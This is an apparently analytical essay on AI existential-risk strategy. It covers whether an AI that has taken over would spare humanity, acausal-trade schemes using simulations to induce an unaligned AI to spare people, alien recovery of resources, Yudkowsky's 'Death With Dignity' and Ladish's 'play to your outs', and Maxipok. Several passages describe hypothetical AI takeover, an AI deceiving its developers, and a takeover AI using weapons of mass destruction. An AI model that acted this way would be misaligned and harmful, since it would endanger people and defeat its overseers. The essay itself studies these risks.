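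One reader objected that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy of a hundred billion stars. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her fruit budget on apples. By the same reasoning, an AI with a slight preference for saving humanity would still take the galaxy. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources. He thinks this is a natural motive, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The reader's objection is strong against an AI that cares only about how much of the universe it can convert to its purposes, but weaker against one that also cares about how it treats others.

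How much this matters for D depends on a person's values. If value is proportional to resources, a surviving Earth hardly changes D. But someone might give a safe and free Earth 10 points out of 100, even if AI controlled everything else, and expect that outcome after 30% of takeovers. Her D is then 3%. With S at 5%, failed worlds contribute 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0285, nearly three times as much as surviving worlds with an F of 20%. Preventing a takeover is worth 17 points to her, instead of the 20 it would be worth if D were zero. Raising the chance of a safe and free Earth after a takeover from 30% to 40% would add 0.0095, about as much as 5.6 extra points of survival, so she has good reason to ask what would make an AI more likely to leave people alone.

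### Other civilisations as replacements

If humanity disappeared without leaving a powerful AI behind, another civilisation might use the resources humanity would have used. Forethought thinks that if only *Homo sapiens* died out, other life on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilisation. It also gives about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did.

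The philosopher Andreas Mogensen is more doubtful that a second civilisation would arise on Earth. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), he argued that evolution may not tend to produce a culture that accumulates technology. If it doesn't, an engineered pandemic that killed every human could permanently end intelligent life originating on Earth.

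In *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, Maxime Riché estimates that other spacefaring civilisations would eventually take at least 84% of the resources humanity would have used. He got this figure by measuring the area of a graph from simulations that Tristan Cook published in 2022. Finnveden's more conservative 2019 model gives 64%.

If aliens would get as much value from each unit of resources as humans would, then with an F of 20% and a recovery rate of 84%, the value of the region after human extinction is 16.8%. Preventing extinction then gains only 3.2 percentage points. Riché concludes that, compared with making a human civilisation in space well aligned, reducing the risk of extinction from nuclear or biological weapons could be 84% less important than people usually assume.

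The estimate depends on a choice of decision theory. A person who follows causal decision theory considers only what her own action causes. If she follows evidential decision theory, she chooses the action she would be most glad to learn she had taken. If the universe is large enough to contain exact copies of her, her choice is also evidence of what they will do. Crowded universes contain more copies, so she gives those universes more weight in her decision.

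An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two kinds of universe are equally likely. In the empty kind, humanity is alone and nobody would replace it. In the crowded kind, there are 100 copies of humanity. Each copy would get a tenth as many resources as humanity would in the empty universe, and others would recover 90% of those resources if humanity died out.

| | Weight of the empty universe | Weight of the crowded universe | Average recovery |
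|---|---|---|---|
| Without copies | 1 | 0.1 | 8% |
| With copies | 1 | 100 × 0.1 = 10 | 82% |

Someone who counts only her own civilisation should expect almost nothing to replace it, even with the same beliefs about aliens. Riché says his hypothesis is mostly incorrect under pure causal decision theory, where he puts the recovery rate at no more than 50% on Cook's model and 1% on Finnveden's. He argues that someone unsure which decision theory is right should still act mainly on the evidential one, because the number of copies makes the stakes so much larger. This won't persuade people who distrust any rule that favours the theory with the largest stakes.

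Riché considers two corrections to his 84% figure. Resources may decay before anyone collects them, which he guesses would lower the figure to about 79%. A later civilisation on Earth would raise it, since the planet should remain habitable for another one to two billion years.

A critic has also questioned whether alien futures would be as good as human ones, because people today have some influence over what humanity does but none over what aliens do. Riché answers that he is comparing averages, and that nobody knows enough about human or alien ancestry to predict which leads to better futures. Both points can be true, since influence over the human future is a reason to value it more highly only if people use that influence successfully.

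An AI takeover remains just as serious, because a misaligned AI could spread through space and take resources that aliens would have put to good use. Riché says that a misaligned AI is not comparable to a random pick from the alien civilisations he considers, and that releasing one would be strongly negative. In a comment on *Announcing* (Tremlett, 2025), the page that set the terms of the debate week, Greenblatt described a takeover in which the AIs spare most people but the long-term result is still somewhat worse than if all life on Earth had died first, because aliens had a 50% chance of colonising most of the region and shared more of our preferences than the AIs did.

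Suppose F is 20%, and aliens would use half of our resources and use them as well as humans would. The region is then worth 20 points if humanity survives, 10 if life on Earth dies out, and 0 if an AI fills it with worthless structures. Preventing an extinction gains 10 points, and preventing a takeover gains 20. Keeping an AI that has already taken over from ever leaving the solar system gains about 10, so there is some reason to work on that too.

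Forethought handles aliens differently, by counting only the difference that life from Earth makes. In a simplified version of the same example, extinction stays at 0, the average surviving future falls from 20 to 10, and the best one falls from 100 to 90. F therefore drops from 20% to about 11%, which strengthens the argument from scale for work on flourishing. But a takeover by a worthless AI now scores −10, so it falls outside the band around zero and would count as survival. To avoid this, Forethought suggests setting the zero point at a takeover by non-conscious AIs that spread and pursue a worthless goal.

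### Trade between surviving and failed worlds

An AI might also spare people because a civilisation that survived somewhere else would reward it for doing so. This is a form of acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other will do. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) describes how this could work.

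A civilisation that solves alignment and spreads through space would run many simulations of societies about to build advanced AI. The simulations would have to be good enough to fool an AI that has only just taken over. If the simulated AI spares the people and commits to leaving them free on Earth for at least a billion years, the simulators would reveal themselves and give it 10 planets in the real universe. It would have to commit before it becomes clever enough to test whether its world is real. If it harms people or starts testing first, it would get at most a server to run on.

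An AI that takes over the real Earth would face the same choice without knowing that its world is real. If it spares people, it gives up 1 planet if the world is real and gains 10 if the world is a simulation. An AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible and gives each possibility a 50% chance would expect to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 planets from sparing people. It does better by sparing them whenever the chance of being in a simulation is above 1 in 11.

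The survivors can make simulations more common by running more, but they have to give up planets for each one. Suppose a share p of civilisations survives, and each survivor runs n simulations with a reward of r planets in each. For every civilisation there are then p × n simulated AIs and 1 − p real ones. Sparing people is worthwhile for the AI if p × n × r is greater than 1 − p, so each survivor must be ready to give up more than (1 − p) ÷ p planets in total. This threshold is 1 planet if half of all civilisations survive, 99 if 1% do, and about a billion if one in a billion does. Even a billion planets would be a tiny fraction of a region with around 10²² stars.

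An AI that spares people may lose more than one planet, because sparing them could delay its expansion. Matolcsi cites an estimate by Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. If aliens are expanding towards us, he thinks the loss could be as much as one part in 100 million. To compensate for a loss that large, survivors who make up 1% of civilisations would each have to give up about a millionth of their resources for every year of delay.

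### Who would pay

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubts that enough payers exist. Part of his argument uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which history constantly splits into branches. He thinks that how hard the problem is and how competent we are have probably already settled our fate. A person can therefore put survival at 20% even if humanity survives in almost none of the branches from our present situation. The same distinction between credence and objective chance makes survival hard to influence in Forethought's hidden-difficulty model.

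If survival required 75 coin flips to all land the right way, humanity would survive in only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²². Even if the survivors gave up everything they had, they could offer each failed branch only about a quarter of a star. The AI could lose far more than that from the delay involved in sparing humanity.

Branches that split off long ago may have much better odds of survival. Matolcsi sees no reason to count from the present and suggests starting 200 years ago. Soares answers that these more distant branches would have far more failed worlds to rescue and would struggle to work out which ones had really existed. If one such branch in a billion survived and each had to divide its resources among 2⁵⁰ equally plausible candidates, the survivors still couldn't give each candidate a single star. Matolcsi replies that the simulated AI needn't resemble the real one, as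 long as neither can tell which it is. Soares thinks a capable AI could tell, because it could estimate how likely a mind like its own was to arise in the real world. They did not settle this point, and much of the scheme depends on it.

Soares also suspects that the survivors would rather spend their resources on other things, because one big universe may be more than twice as good as two small ones. Matolcsi finds this hard to reconcile with warnings that AI will kill people's children. If those deaths matter that much, he argues, a civilisation should be willing to spend a billionth of its wealth to prevent them. He adds that the whole civilisation needn't agree, since a few people with their own planets could pay.

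Greenblatt replies to Soares by expanding the group of contributors to include every civilisation that looks about as competent as ours does today, including alien ones, and having them insure one another. Even in the worst tenth of cases, where alignment turns out to be very hard, he expects more than 0.1% of these civilisations to keep control of their AI. If 0.1% survive and sparing people takes a billionth of an AI's resources, each survivor has to give up about a millionth of its own resources.

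Soares compared this to sharing an insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. Greenblatt answered that people would happily join such a pool at age ten, before anyone knew who would smoke. Soares still thinks the failures could be so closely correlated that hardly anyone is left to make the AI an offer, and that others may make it a better one. He also worries that aliens might bargain for something other than what people would want.

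The trade could fail even if enough civilisations were willing to take part. For example, Matolcsi says an AI might refuse to take the idea of a simulation seriously, or might want things so terrible that no decent civilisation would reward it. He also expects that an AI racing to take over would use weapons of mass destruction if they improved its chances, because having its reward reduced for killing people would matter little compared with the chance to win the universe.

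The trade lowers F a little to raise D a little. Someone who values futures in proportion to their resources should reject it, because the surviving civilisation gives up more planets than it saves. Matolcsi accepts this but supports the trade because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. He still wants people to prevent a takeover in the ordinary way. A person who shares his motives could find that D is well above zero, which would make survival less urgent than her p(doom) suggests. But she would have little reason to switch from prevention to planning the trade. Greenblatt points out that nobody has to work out the details now, because the civilisations that survive will make the decisions that matter. The trade also takes fewer planets from each surviving civilisation as more of them survive. If p rises from 1% to 2%, the minimum given up for each planet spared falls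 from 99 planets to 49.

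## Survival plans that rest on an unlikely assumption

A person who puts survival at a few per cent and still wants to prevent a takeover has to choose among plans that will probably fail. Most of them depend on something unlikely, such as a breakthrough in alignment or an agreement between rival governments. She can leave a world out of the comparison if her choice makes no difference there. A world in which her favourite plan fails may not meet that condition, because another plan might still work. She may overlook this and reason that, without the luck her favourite plan needs, everyone dies whatever she does, so she should plan as though she will have it.

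### "Death With Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. He had co-founded MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that had worked on alignment for many years. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and that MIRI hadn't solved it and knew it hadn't. He imagined researchers who study the inner workings of a new AI system and notice that it may be planning to deceive its developers. Their managers ask what they can do about this, and nobody knows. The managers carry on because the warning may be wrong and competitors are close behind. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world about a year later.

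When the odds are this poor, people may see no reason to go on, because doubling the chance of survival takes it, in Yudkowsky's words, "from 0% to 0%". He suggests that they aim instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, measured in the log-odds of survival, a scale on which doubling even a tiny chance counts as progress. Dignity in this sense doesn't mean accepting death. When a questioner in the essay asks whether people should stop fighting a hopeless battle, Yudkowsky replies that stopping could hardly raise the log-odds.

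Some readers took the essay for a joke because of its date. Its last question is whether it is an April Fools' joke, and Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" before telling the questioner to work out what is true. A colleague at MIRI, after checking with Yudkowsky, explained in the comments that only the title and that last answer were jokes. Yudkowsky had already used the idea of dying with dignity in a discussion published in November 2021. Not everyone at MIRI was as pessimistic as he was. In a small survey about a year before the essay, the five MIRI researchers who replied gave chances of failure of 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

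He advises preparing for a surprise that nobody can describe in advance. He calls it a miracle, meaning that his picture of the world turns out to be wrong in a helpful way. In the 2021 discussion he said he wanted a group of trustworthy people who could run large machine-learning projects without publishing them. He had only a few ideas for the group to try, and didn't think much of them, but he thought a lucky break might be useless without such a group. He doesn't expect such luck often, because an engineer who misunderstands rockets will usually see hers explode early rather than fly perfectly on half the fuel.

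### How optimistic assumptions multiply

In the essay, the questioner has a clever scheme for saving the world and wants to act as if it will work, because everyone dies if it doesn't. Yudkowsky objects that people who reason like this rarely stop at one assumption. They assume away each new unpleasant fact for the same reason, and soon they are planning for a world that almost certainly isn't real.

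Suppose an alignment researcher wants to use AI systems to check one another's work. Her plan would save humanity if the systems can't secretly cooperate, and she gives this a 20% chance. She sensibly puts aside a second plan, which has a 10% chance of saving humanity. A few months later she realises that the checks will take years to develop, so she assumes that governments will slow AI down. Then she finds that the checks are too expensive for any company to want, so she assumes that the leading company will pay anyway. She gives each new assumption a 20% chance as well.

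| Assumptions behind the first plan | Chance that they all hold | Chance that the second plan works |
|---|---|---|
| The AI systems can't cooperate | 20% | 10% |
| Governments also slow AI down | 4% | 10% |
| The leading company also pays | 0.8% | 10% |

Each new assumption seems acceptable to her because she compares her plan with certain death, and even a 0.8% chance is better than that. But her actual alternative is the second plan, which became the better choice as soon as she needed a second assumption and is more than 12 times as likely to work once she needs a third.

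The table treats the assumptions as independent. If a government that slows AI down would probably also make companies pay for safety checks, the third assumption might have a 60% chance of holding once the first two do. The chance that all three hold would then be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.4%, still much lower than 10%. To calculate the combined chance, she has to estimate the probability of each assumption given that the earlier ones hold, then multiply.

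Yudkowsky's rule is that if expected utility ever justified risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could make "exactly one of them, ever". Taken literally, this is too strict. A plan that needs two independent assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being true, has a 36% chance of working, which is better than a plan with one assumption at 20%. But he complains that most people don't notice how many assumptions they have made, and a limit of one is easier to remember than a running product of probabilities.

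He also thinks people overestimate the chance of each assumption. If a scheme in an untested field seems at first to have a 40% chance of working, he puts its real chance at about zero. Even if a scheme looked certain to him, he would give it perhaps 50%. He has no data for these discounts, but a small exercise by another LessWrong author suggests that people do overestimate such chances.

In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*, Raemon (2024) describes giving three junior alignment researchers levels of *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game. Players normally learn by trying things out, but he asked for a complete plan in advance, with a probability for each step. All three decided that their level was impossible unless some assumption was true, and they gave that assumption a chance of about 70% even though they didn't find it very plausible in itself. When the plan failed, they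 chose another assumption and again gave it about 70%, then did the same a third time. All nine predictions were wrong. If the estimates had been accurate and the attempts independent, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 38,000, including one estimate that a participant lowered to 60%.

A later group, which included more experienced and more pessimistic people, did better. One participant solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had estimated a suitably low chance of success. A third gave himself about a 50% chance on each of three attempts and was shaken by how unexpected his mistakes were. The exercise can't show how often real research plans fail, because it involved very few people and the game's levels are designed to be counterintuitive. The players knew that the level had a solution, so ruling out other solutions was a good reason to believe in the one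 that remained. They went wrong because they had ruled out far fewer than they thought. Alignment researchers don't know whether their problem has a solution at all, so "it must be true or we are doomed" is even weaker evidence for them.

### What a false assumption can cost

A failed plan takes away the chance to try a better one, and it may also make survival less likely, for example by using up money that other projects need or by turning governments against everyone who works on AI risk. Suppose a plan raises the chance of survival by 50 percentage points if its assumptions hold and lowers it by 1 point if they don't. If it rests on one assumption with a 20% chance of holding, the average effect is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 points. With three independent assumptions at 20% each, it is 0.008 × 50 − 0.992 × 1, or about −0.6 points. The plan does more harm than good on average if the chance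 that all its assumptions hold is below about 2%.

An extreme pessimist can answer that she has nothing to lose. If the chance of survival is only 0.2% without her plan, the plan can't lower it by more than 0.2 points, and a 0.8% chance of raising it by 50 points is an expected gain of 0.4 points. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument requires her to be very confident in her pessimism. Suppose she gives a 1% chance that the optimists are right and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving without her plan. If the plan would halve that chance, she should expect this possibility alone to lower the chance of survival by about 0.01 × 45 = 0.45 points, which is more than she hopes to gain. Most of the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed were far more optimistic than she is, so from their point of view she would be endangering a world that is likely to survive.

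Yudkowsky also distrusts such schemes because the people who invent them often dismiss counterarguments. One of his examples is the suggestion that people who know the truth should lie about how much hope there is, to keep everyone calm and collect money from supporters. If a real opportunity appeared, the liars would have to persuade the same supporters to act on the truth, and nobody would have a reason to believe them. He compares this with robbing a bank to help the poor. Some people count the money for the poor as a consequence of the robbery but forget the loss of trust in banks, so they think anyone who cares only about consequences should rob banks. He advises them to stop reasoning about expected utility and go by their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

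One reader answered that preserving humanity matters more than any rule, so people should break an ethical rule if that raises the chance of survival by even one in 100,000. Another replied that people who estimate such small effects often get even the direction wrong. Nobody can estimate the effect of a political or technical scheme that precisely, so a gain of one in 100,000 is a poor reason to do something with obvious harms. The objection doesn't rule out that breaking a rule could sometimes be worthwhile.

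### Playing to your outs

In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, published days after Yudkowsky's essay, Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that survival is very unlikely and that people should try to raise its log-odds. But he disliked the name "dying with dignity" because it made him think of terminally ill patients who no longer want to fight, which he found demotivating.

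His alternative comes from *Magic: The Gathering*, a game in which each player draws cards from a shuffled deck. When a player is so far behind that limiting the damage would only delay her defeat, she should look for her outs, the cards that could still win the game, and play as though she will draw one.

Suppose she has 40 cards left and will lose unless her next card wins the game. Two cards would win if she saves her resources this turn, and three others would win if she spends them. She should spend them, which gives her a 7.5% chance of winning instead of 5%. She will lose more heavily in the other 92.5% of cases, but that doesn't matter because a narrow defeat is worth no more than a heavy one. If she saved her resources because she was fond of the first two cards, she would be making the mistake that Yudkowsky describes.

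Ladish recognises that the world is much more complicated than a card game, and he tells readers not to bet on any particular clever scheme. People may need to spend most of their time looking for outs, such as new alignment methods, exceptionally talented researchers, or policies that would allow more time and weaken the race between AI developers. If they can't find an out, they should keep looking rather than pretend that the nearest thing to one will work.

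He also defends working on a plan that needs several unlikely things to go right. He argues that any plan that succeeds will probably need several, and that a person can reasonably work on one even if she doubts that the others will happen in time. If survival requires three things with a 20% chance each, its chance is 0.8%. Raising one of them to 30% increases the total by half, to 1.2%. The researcher with the AI checkers went wrong because she stopped counting, so she no longer knew that her other plan had a better chance.

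The comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* mostly discuss how the world differs from a card game. A *Magic* player knows what is in her deck, but as Joe Collman pointed out, nobody knows all the ways humanity could survive. Someone who plays to the outs she can think of may be destroying others she hasn't noticed. Suppose she knows of one route to survival with a 1% chance, while routes she doesn't know about have a combined chance of 3%. If her plan doubles the first figure and halves the second, the total falls from 4% to 3.5%, even though she thinks she has doubled humanity's chances. She can make this mistake without consciously believing that no other route exists, if she never asks whether there are others.

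Another commenter added that if one of your remaining ways to win a game is for the next few turns to go less badly than you fear, ordinary good play usually works better than a desperate gamble. This probably applies to AI too, since a pessimist's best hope may be that the situation is less bad than she thinks.

People also worried that talk of outs could encourage reckless or violent acts. Ladish answered that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work, and that playing to your outs is not a license to carry out bad plans. Collman thought that most readers would take the advice well but a few might not, and that it is much easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. Ladish agreed that this was a legitimate concern, but thought it helped that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly. He gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo,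 the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The example is only partly reassuring, because the cult failed in its larger aims but still killed more than a dozen people.

Even a real out may not be worth playing for. In most games, a player should accept any sacrifice that improves her chance of winning, because the worst win is still better than the best loss. The same isn't true in life. As one commenter noted, a drastic measure that causes a lot of suffering might be justified if it made survival 2% more likely, but it would be much harder to justify at 0.02%. If the measure were the best out available, someone following the advice to play to their outs would take it in either case.

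### When to plan for an unlikely world

Planning for an unlikely world is sound if the plan needs only one assumption, no alternative has a better chance, and little is lost if the assumption is false. A plan with several assumptions can also pass this test if the planner multiplies their probabilities and treats the product as the probability of a single assumption. The next table applies the test to three projects that would take the same amount of work. It shows changes in the chance of survival in percentage points, and all the numbers are invented.

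| Project | Chance that the assumption holds | Change if it holds | Change if it doesn't | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft technical rules for a worldwide halt | 3% | +20 | 0 | +0.60 |
| Build a trusted research team that could use many kinds of lucky break | 10% | +8 | 0 | +0.80 |
| Raise money for a halt by lying about its chances | 3% | +30 | −1 | −0.07 |

Drafting the rules is a reasonable project because it depends on only one unlikely event and does no harm if that event never happens. It ranks slightly below the research team because the team has more ways to be useful, but it would rank higher if the chance of a halt were 5% instead of 3%. Lying would do the most good if governments agreed to a halt, but its average effect is negative because it does a little damage in the other 97% of cases.

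Yudkowsky's advice is closest to the second project. He claims that the surviving worlds are mostly ones where people faced the facts, kept up their skills and were ready when something unexpected helped them. He can't know this, but it fits the argument that surviving worlds may be very different from one another. If they are, a plan for one will be useless in most others, while honest habits and a capable team would help in many. But such general preparation may not add much in any of them. When asked in the 2021 discussion how he would reassign the field's researchers, Yudkowsky first answered that he didn't know.

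Ladish is closer to the first project, since he wants people to find specific routes to survival and work on them. His approach passes the test as long as those people keep comparing their routes with others and allow for the ones they can't see. When a commenter pressed him on this, he said he didn't currently know of any outs and was working on things that outs might require, which is very similar to what Yudkowsky recommends.

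A *Magic* player who reviewed *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025) gave an example of playing to his outs. He might rely on an event with a 10% chance followed by an independent event with a 30% chance, which gives him a 3% chance of winning. In a card game, this is correct if every other line of play has less than a 3% chance. The essay expresses doubt that anyone can devise such a complete plan for surviving AI, and more optimism about partial improvements, such as a better understanding of how AI systems work internally or conversations with governments.

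The two writers agree on most of what people should do. Both want to raise the log-odds of survival, both tell people to believe what the evidence supports, and both reject reckless schemes. Ladish says the strategies are identical. A MIRI colleague's summary of Yudkowsky's position also allows people to pursue specific outs. According to this summary, the best ideas already seem likely to work or would work in many scenarios. If there are none, people should at least avoid plans that need several miracles, and choose a miracle that is unusually likely. The two writers mainly disagree about which mistake is more common. Yudkowsky mostly sees people who fool themselves about bad plans, while Ladish is more worried that people have stopped trying to make good ones.

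### Motivation when the odds are poor

People often do nothing when every option is unlikely to succeed, even if one is clearly better than the rest. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short summary of Yudkowsky's essay, lists three ways to avoid this. A person can change her psychology so that long odds no longer discourage her, which would be ideal but is very hard. She can convince herself that she will probably succeed. Or she can change her goal from saving humanity to raising the log-odds that it survives, as Yudkowsky proposes.

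According to the summary, Yudkowsky makes this choice because a false belief affects other beliefs. If a researcher convinces herself that governments will slow AI down, she may also misjudge how long she has to finish her research, which companies will matter and whom she needs to persuade. If she changes only her goal, her forecasts stay accurate.

Even with a new goal, she can choose the wrong plan if she measures the goal badly. Log-odds rise whenever probability rises, so the plan with the highest overall chance of human survival also has the highest log-odds. But the two measures can rank plans differently if she calculates the log-odds separately for each possible world and then averages them. Suppose there is a 90% chance that she lives in a nearly hopeless world, where one project would double the chance of survival from 0.001% to 0.002%. There is a 10% chance that she lives in a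 more hopeful world, where another project would raise the chance from 50% to 55%. The first project adds about 0.62 to the average log-odds and the second only about 0.02, so the first scores about 31 times higher. Yet the second adds 0.5 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, while the first adds less than 0.001. She can avoid this mistake by averaging the probabilities before converting to log-odds.

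TurnTrout, the pen name of an alignment researcher, has a different worry about the new goal. He imagines that his mother is starving inside a professionally locked vault and that he is no burglar. He thinks he would search less well if he looked for a dignified attempt to open the door than if he simply tried to get her out, even knowing he would probably fail. *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* answers that this is true only of people who are bad at making dignified plans. That is right by Yudkowsky's definition, under which the most dignified plan is the one most likely to open the vault. But TurnTrout's claim is about how his own mind works, so the definition can't show that he is wrong.

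The commenter AI_WAIFU rejected the phrase more bluntly, feeling that trying to help humanity die with dignity amounts to giving up, whatever the odds or the best course of action. AI_WAIFU also expected the idea to make people less effective. Ladish reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation because Yudkowsky kept saying every plan would fail. Other people found the essay helpful. One reader decided to work on alignment after realising the experts weren't going to solve it. Another had needed a period of mourning in 2017 but didn't want to work in that mood every day. A third thought that people who come to terms with the danger early will be calmer, and so more useful, if a real chance appears at the last moment.

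These people were describing what keeps them working, not arguing about the chance of survival. TurnTrout explicitly assumed that Yudkowsky was right about that chance. The same phrase could help one researcher and discourage another, and nobody in the debate offered more than personal experience as evidence. A person can therefore choose whichever phrase helps her most, but her choice doesn't change the result of multiplying three chances of 20%.

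### What Yudkowsky and MIRI have argued for since

In the 2022 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that getting people to listen wasn't the main problem, because if the careful companies stopped, a less careful one would carry on. His later article *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* calls for stopping all of them. It argues that a six-month pause won't fix the situation and that governments need an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If the United States went first, it would have to show China that it was trying to prevent a disaster and not to gain an advantage. If he could write the laws freely, Yudkowsky might allow AI systems that only solve problems in biology, but not if this made the rest of the plan any harder.

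MIRI also changed direction, announcing that policy and communication would probably become higher priorities than research and that it would try to bring its main ideas into public debate by speaking frankly. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that argues for an international halt. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim in the earlier essay that people in the surviving worlds survive partly because they talked openly about the danger, even at the risk of causing panic.

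A halt may look like the kind of bet Yudkowsky had warned against, because it needs governments to agree, inspectors to detect secret training runs, and the agreement to last until somebody finds a safe way forward. If these have chances of 20%, 50% and 50%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, the halt has a 5% chance of saving humanity. Yudkowsky thinks technical work has almost no chance of succeeding in the time available, so for him even 5% would be better than the alternatives. The same halt would be less attractive to someone who expects alignment to be moderately difficult, because she has other options with a higher chance of success.

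A halt also differs from an ordinary out because it would make other outs more likely. It would give alignment researchers more time, whichever method turns out to work, and governments more time to build institutions. So Yudkowsky is relying on one political event but not on one technical solution. In 2022 he advised preparing for many possible surprises, and a halt would leave more years for one of them to happen.

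The harm from failure is harder to judge. Yudkowsky wants governments to be ready to attack a data centre that breaks the agreement, even if this raises the risk of nuclear war. Readers disagreed about whether this was extreme. One supporter wrote that enforcing a treaty is very different from individuals taking drastic action on their own, and referred anyone who confused the two to the 2022 essay. Most of the danger of war would arise only after governments had agreed to a halt and begun to enforce it. If they never agree, a campaign for a treaty wastes little more than the campaigners' time.

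A partial halt could be worse than no halt, since only the most careful developers might stop. Suppose a campaign makes a full halt 1 percentage point more likely and a partial halt 4 points more likely. A pessimist thinks a full halt would raise the chance of survival from 5% to 45%, and a partial one would lower it to 3%. By her estimates, the campaign changes the chance of survival by 0.01 × 40 − 0.04 × 2 = 0.32 points. An optimist thinks a full halt would raise the chance from 80% to 90%, and a partial one would lower it to 76%. By his estimates, the campaign changes it by 0.01 × 10 − 0.04 × 4 = −0.06 points, so he has reason to oppose the campaign unless the campaigners can make a partial halt less likely.

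## Whether reducing existential risk should come before everything else

The researcher could avoid weighing survival against flourishing if she accepted Maxipok, Nick Bostrom's rule that preventing existential catastrophe comes first. She would then rank projects only by how much they raise S. Bostrom meant the rule for people who act out of impartial concern for humanity, so it doesn't cover what she owes her family and friends.

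### Bostrom's case for Maxipok

The argument starts from how many people could live in the future. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates this number for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10¹³ stars. With advanced technology, each star might power 10⁴² computer operations per second, and simulating a human mind takes roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. The supercluster could therefore support 10³⁸ simulated minds, so each century of delay in settling it would mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives. Even if each star supported only 10 billion biological humans, every second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

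Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, should care far more about safety than about speed, even though these numbers seem to support developing technology as fast as possible. He called reducing existential risk their "priority number one, two, three and four". Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. If a settled civilisation would last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would reduce its value by 1%, about as much as adding one percentage point to the risk that it never exists.

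Other moral views lead to the same conclusion if they place significant value on there being more good lives and don't heavily discount the future. The argument is weaker for someone who cares only about people alive now and expects none of them to live long enough to benefit from settling space. Bostrom estimated that, on that view, sudden extinction would deprive each of the six billion people then alive of about 40 years of life, which is terrible but comparable to the harm from poverty and disease.

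Even if safety matters more than speed, it may not matter more than the quality of the civilisation that settles the galaxies. Bostrom addressed quality in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), where he defended Maxipok and replied to a criticism by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. He pointed out that becoming permanently stuck in a radically worse future counts as an existential catastrophe, so people who follow Maxipok would already try to prevent it. He also suggested that many civilisations that start out good enough would gradually approach the best possible course. If both points are right, little is left for separate work on flourishing to achieve.

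### Existential impact and trajectory impact

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against Maxipok. They agree with Bostrom that the long-term future matters most, but think people can improve it in ways other than preventing a catastrophe. To compare the two kinds of improvement, they split the value of an action into two parts.

Let C stand for an existential catastrophe and V for the value of the future. Let x be the action someone is considering and b the baseline, in which she wastes the time or money instead. Then:

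- P_x is the probability of avoiding C if she does x.
- K_x is the expected value of V if she does x and avoids C.
- P_b and K_b are the same two quantities for the baseline.

If a catastrophe leaves a future worth nothing, the expected value of doing x is P_x × K_x, which is S times F with x taken into account. The impact of x is the difference from the baseline, P_xK_x − P_bK_b. Subtracting P_xK_b and adding it back doesn't change the total, but it allows us to group the terms:

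impact = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

The existential impact, (P_x − P_b)K_b, is the change in the chance of survival multiplied by the value a surviving future would have had without the action. The trajectory impact, P_x(K_x − K_b), is the change in the value of a surviving future multiplied by the chance of survival with the action.

MacAskill and Assadi use the example of a strong world government. In their scenario, terrorists with advanced biological weapons could kill everyone on Earth, and the risk of extinction from such an attack this century is 1%. A world government would remove this risk, but it would also reduce moral and cultural diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would lower the value of the future by 5%.

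Suppose there are no other risks and a surviving future without the world government is worth 100. The chance of survival is then 0.99 without the world government (P_b) and 1 with it (P_x), and the value of a surviving future is 100 without it (K_b) and 95 with it (K_x). The existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The total is −4, so the expected value falls from 99 to 95. Anyone who follows Maxipok should still support the world government, because it raises the chance of survival and a permanent loss of 5% is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

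### Why Maxipok follows from dichotomy

Because a rule can give one wrong answer and still be useful, MacAskill and Assadi test a more precise version that allows for small mistakes. Under this version, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action with a near-best overall impact also has nearly the largest existential impact available. For example, an action with at least 90% of the greatest possible overall impact would need at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

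Suppose one project has an existential impact of 5 and no trajectory impact, while another has an existential impact of 1 and a trajectory impact of 10. The second project is better, with a total impact of 11 rather than 5, but it has only 20% of the first project's existential impact. If high-stakes choices often look like this, the precise version of Maxipok is false.

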